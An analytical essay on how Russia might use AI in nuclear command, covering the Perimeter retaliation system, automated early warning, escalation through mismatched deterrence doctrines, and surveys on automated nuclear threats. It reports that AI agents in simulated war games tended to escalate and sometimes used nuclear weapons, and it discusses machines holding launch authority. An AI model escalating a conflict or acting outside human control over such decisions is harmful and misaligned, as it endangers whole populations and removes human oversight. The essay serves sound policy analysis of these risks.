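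## What could Russian military AI mean for nuclear command and the risk of escalation?

In the 2024 report for CNAS, Bendett judged that Russia is "likely to apply AI in its nuclear forces command, control, management, and use." This forecast doesn't include letting a machine decide to launch. Fox News reported that nuclear AI was at the top of Russia's list, a much stronger claim than "likely." Bendett was more modest when he spoke to Fox. He expects the nuclear forces to get AI tools that work alongside human analysts, because officials keep describing AI as a way to analyze data and help people decide.

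The evidence is best for "management." Dmitry Stefanovich, a nuclear analyst at the Russian Academy of Sciences, describes a neural network, made public in 2018, that predicts the remaining working life of missile system parts. Its developers tested it on air conditioners. The evidence for "command" is mainly statements of intent. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) quotes experts at a Defense Ministry research center who wrote in 2021 that Russia needed AI to analyze the situation when deciding whether to use strategic nuclear forces, but wanted officials to keep the final decision. Stefanovich writes that elements of AI already support decisions about these forces, but his concrete examples come from maintenance and supply. "Use" could mean choosing targets or steering warheads past defenses, neither of which requires AI to decide on a launch.

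### What Perimeter is reported to do

Bendett's main nuclear example is Perimeter, a Soviet-built backup for ordering retaliation, known in the West as the Dead Hand. Ryabikhin (2019) explains in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that in the ordinary system, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal, and the missile forces need a code from at least two of them before they may launch. Perimeter exists in case an attack destroys that system. The Defense Ministry dates it to 1986, and General Karakayev, who commands the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was still on duty.

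Ryabikhin warns that official sources reveal almost nothing about how Perimeter works and that most accounts come from rumor. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) gives the usual version of the first four steps below, and Ryabikhin describes the last.

1. Someone switches the system on.
2. Sensors that measure radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on the country's territory.
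3. If they detect one, the system checks whether its communications link to the leadership still works.
4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead and passes launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.
5. If the official orders retaliation, special missiles take off and radio the launch order to the surviving missiles on land and in submarines.

Software can check sensors and a radio link using fixed rules, so this sequence needs automation but not AI. Ryabikhin mentions an unconfirmed claim that AI software runs the core of the system.

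### Does Perimeter show what Russia prefers?

Bendett writes, in a passage Fox News quoted, that Perimeter's survival "implies the preference for semiautomatic, instead of fully automated, systems." Survival alone is weak evidence of that preference, because governments keep old military equipment for many reasons, and few generals would want to be responsible for scrapping the last guarantee of retaliation.

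Russian officers' statements about nuclear command support him better. According to *Russian thinking on AI integration*, Knowt's study notes on Oleg Shakirov's European Leadership Network paper about nuclear AI, Karakayev calls the system for delivering combat orders automated but not automatic. An automated system needs people to act before an order goes through, whereas an automatic one would carry out the order by itself. Karakayev also rejects the idea that better AI will replace the officers on duty. The notes report a strong consensus among Russian military scholars that people should remain involved in controlling nuclear weapons, however advanced AI becomes.

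Russia made a similar promise abroad in its report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, saying that human judgment plays a "decisive role" in the nuclear field, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The United States promised in its own report to keep a human in the loop both for informing the president's decisions and for executing them. Russia's wording leaves open how much a machine may do to inform nuclear decisions.

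Russia's early warning system suggests that military AI could considerably affect nuclear command and the risk of escalation. Ryabikhin writes that the designers of its missile-detecting satellites planned a visual channel so that an operator could look at the evidence, but later removed it. They argued that top professionals had written the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be emotional. The system now raises the threat level automatically, and the operator can use a separate channel to argue that the warning is a mistake. An extract from the European Leadership Network study describes a detected launch in which staff made the final judgment after analyzing the missile's flight. Russian practice may therefore differ from one part of the system to another.

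The Russian preference, if there is one, seems to be for a person to decide on launch, with much of the information that person sees produced automatically. Stefanovich worries that under this arrangement officers would remain in the chain but might base their whole view of the situation on a machine's conclusions. He also says that fully automatic retaliation is technically feasible, and that delegating launch authority to machines could return to the agenda if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly.

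### Does guaranteed retaliation buy time?

Bendett then argues that Perimeter relieves Russian leaders of the pressure to decide within minutes, and so reduces the risk of a mistaken launch. Without it, a leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles might feel he must fire before they land or lose the chance. If he trusts Perimeter, he can wait, because retaliation will follow even if he dies.

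The false alarm that Petrov recognized in 1983 is a good test of Bendett's argument. Nazir and Imtiaz recount in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that his screen showed five American missiles on their way, at the system's highest level of confidence. If he had passed the warning up and the Soviet leader had had a working Perimeter, which officially came three years later, the leader could have waited for the explosions. None would have come, and Perimeter, which needs a detonation, would have done nothing, so Bendett's argument works for a false warning.

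It works less well if the leader expects a first strike to destroy most of his missiles, since Perimeter can only give orders to those that survive. Bendett also says the system is meant to reduce miscalculation on both sides. But Moscow kept it top secret for many years, and it could hardly reassure Americans while they did not know about it.

A real explosion is harder for Perimeter to handle than a false alarm. A single warhead, launched by accident, could land in Russia while a cyberattack cuts the link to Moscow. The leaders would be alive, but every reported condition for passing authority to the bunker would be met. Ryabikhin argues that even a warhead landing on Russian soil would not justify massive retaliation, because the launch might be a mistake or an act of terrorism. The official in the bunker would have to reach that conclusion with poor information and no way to consult anyone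 outside.

### What a Cold War system says about AI

Perimeter shows how far Moscow has been willing to delegate, but we can learn little from it about software that learns from data. A closer precedent is VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz report that its operators fed it selective data, which tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggression. Although VRYAN had no authority to launch anything, its bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Shoigu's "alarm clock" for predicting wars does a similar job and could go wrong in the same way, especially if most of the campaigns stored in it are American.

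CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) argues that the danger of nuclear AI depends on the role of humans, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and how AI affects the balance between offense and defense. Russia's Perimeter system reportedly keeps a human in the loop, but that person depends almost entirely on information from the machine.

As a backup, Perimeter makes Russia less dependent on its ordinary command system. Suppose, for illustration, that each system has a 20 percent chance of failing to deliver a genuine order after an attack. If the failures are independent, both fail only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But a second system also adds a risk of wrongful launch. If each system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one in a crisis, having both roughly doubles the risk to 0.2 percent. AI could also make the systems less independent. If one warning program informed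 both the president and the official in the bunker, a single error could mislead them both.

The balance between offense and defense determines how safe it is for Russia to wait before launching. If AI helped the United States track mobile launchers and submarines, fewer missiles would survive for Perimeter to command, so Perimeter would be less reassuring even if the system itself stayed the same. According to the European Leadership Network study, Russian authors also worry that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command posts. But Stefanovich expects AI to help Russian missiles survive and get past defenses, which would make waiting safer and Perimeter more reassuring.

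### Would falling behind make Russia take more risks?

Bendett's other argument is about military AI as a whole. He argues that falling behind may make Russia take more risks with AI, because a country that is behind feels vulnerable. This depends on several things being true, and the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

Bondar found that Russia is not competing with the major powers at the frontier of AI. Among the 705 AI-relevant components she examined, American firms supplied about 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory.

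Russia's leaders probably know this, though they don't always admit it. Defense AI Observatory's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* finds that they are driven by hope that AI will close the gap with the West and by fear of AI-enabled technology. But Zatsepina cites Ruslan Tsalikov, a deputy defense minister, who said in 2021 that Russia already had the potential to lead the world in AI.

There is decent evidence that Russian leaders see their lag in military AI as dangerous. Zatsepina reports that they present Western military AI as a threat to Russia's security, and she links their rhetoric to the Soviet urge to "catch up and overtake" the United States. In a Foreign Policy Research Institute study, Nadibaidze cautions that catching up is only part of the motive. Russians also debate what autonomy is good for and see modern technology as part of their country's place in the world, so Russia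 might build many of the same systems even if its leaders felt level with their rivals.

The last link, from feeling vulnerable to accepting more risk, has the least evidence behind it. The closest precedent concerns nuclear weapons. Ryabikhin writes that when Russia's conventional forces decayed in the 1990s and 2000s, its leaders made nuclear deterrence the cornerstone of their security policy. The 1993 military doctrine dropped the Soviet promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which many experts had regarded as propaganda. Weakness did push Russia toward a more dangerous policy, but that policy relied on weapons Russia already trusted, which is a different kind of risk from using immature AI because others have better AI.

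Russia's conduct in Ukraine doesn't settle whether competition in AI is leading it to take more risks. CSIS says Russia applies AI "selectively and ruthlessly" wherever it helps on the battlefield. If Russia took a risk with the V2U drone, jamming at the front explains it at least as well as a desire to match American laboratories. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre, writing for War on the Rocks in 2024, cite Perimeter and Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as signs that other countries may see the risks of nuclear automation differently. However, Perimeter is decades older than the current competition in AI.

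Other countries share Russia's fear of falling behind. Saltini (2023) argues in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications* that this fear might push all five nuclear powers recognized by the Nonproliferation Treaty into a race to integrate AI.

### Different ideas of deterrence

AI could also contribute to a crisis while working as designed. Zatsepina is concerned with inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately and the other mistakes the act for a step toward war. She argues that Russia and the West are prone to this because they mean different things by deterrence. In the West, it means threatening a response so that the opponent does not act. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining," and it includes taking the initiative in both peacetime and war.

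Suppose Russia disperses its mobile missiles during a crisis to make NATO hold back. A Western program trained on the assumption that deterrence looks passive might classify the move as preparation for an attack. NATO then puts its bombers on alert, and a Russian program built on equally suspicious assumptions reports that an attack is coming.

Better training data could correct some of this, since Russian doctrine is public. But under its 2024 nuclear policy, Russia aims to keep opponents uncertain about the scale, time and place of retaliation, so it is withholding some of what a program would need. People also misread each other, but software adds the danger that the same mistaken assumption could reach every headquarters at once and look like an objective finding.

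Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about Russia's actual use of AI in nuclear decision-making. In the simulated war games she cites, published in 2024, AI agents tended to escalate and sometimes used nuclear weapons. She calls such experiments limited and stylized, and those agents were also much weaker than 2026 models.

### Automation as a threat

Perimeter was built to retaliate, but in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz ask whether Russia could also use automation to get its way in a war it had started. A threat to begin a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A leader might make the threat more believable by handing the decision to a computer, which fear of the consequences wouldn't stop.

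They tested the idea on British citizens and members of Parliament. Everyone read a scenario in which Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and Putin had vaguely warned NATO against using missiles or strike aircraft there. Participants then read an explicit nuclear threat. In one version, Putin would decide whether to carry it out, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both. The second public survey was a harder test because it dropped a sentence stressing that the computer would make the final decision.

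| Effect of automating the explicit threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Willingness to defy the threat | Lower; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
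| Perceived risk of accidental use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The 2026 article says that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. That fits the citizens in the first survey, but the MPs became less willing to defy Russia without thinking a nuclear strike any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought an automated threat would make it easier to justify to voters a decision to back down. Making the threat explicit raised the MPs' estimate of the chance of a strike from 34.3 to 38.5 percent, a larger effect than automating it had.

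The scenario also gave Putin an advantage, because participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. In a real crisis he would have to convince NATO of that, and also that he had no hidden way to switch it off. If he really couldn't switch it off, a faulty radar could start a nuclear war he didn't want. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a launch, partly because the machine would have so little data to learn from and because an enemy might fool it. Putin would also be giving up a decision that Russia's highest leadership strictly oversees, according to the country's own 2026 report.
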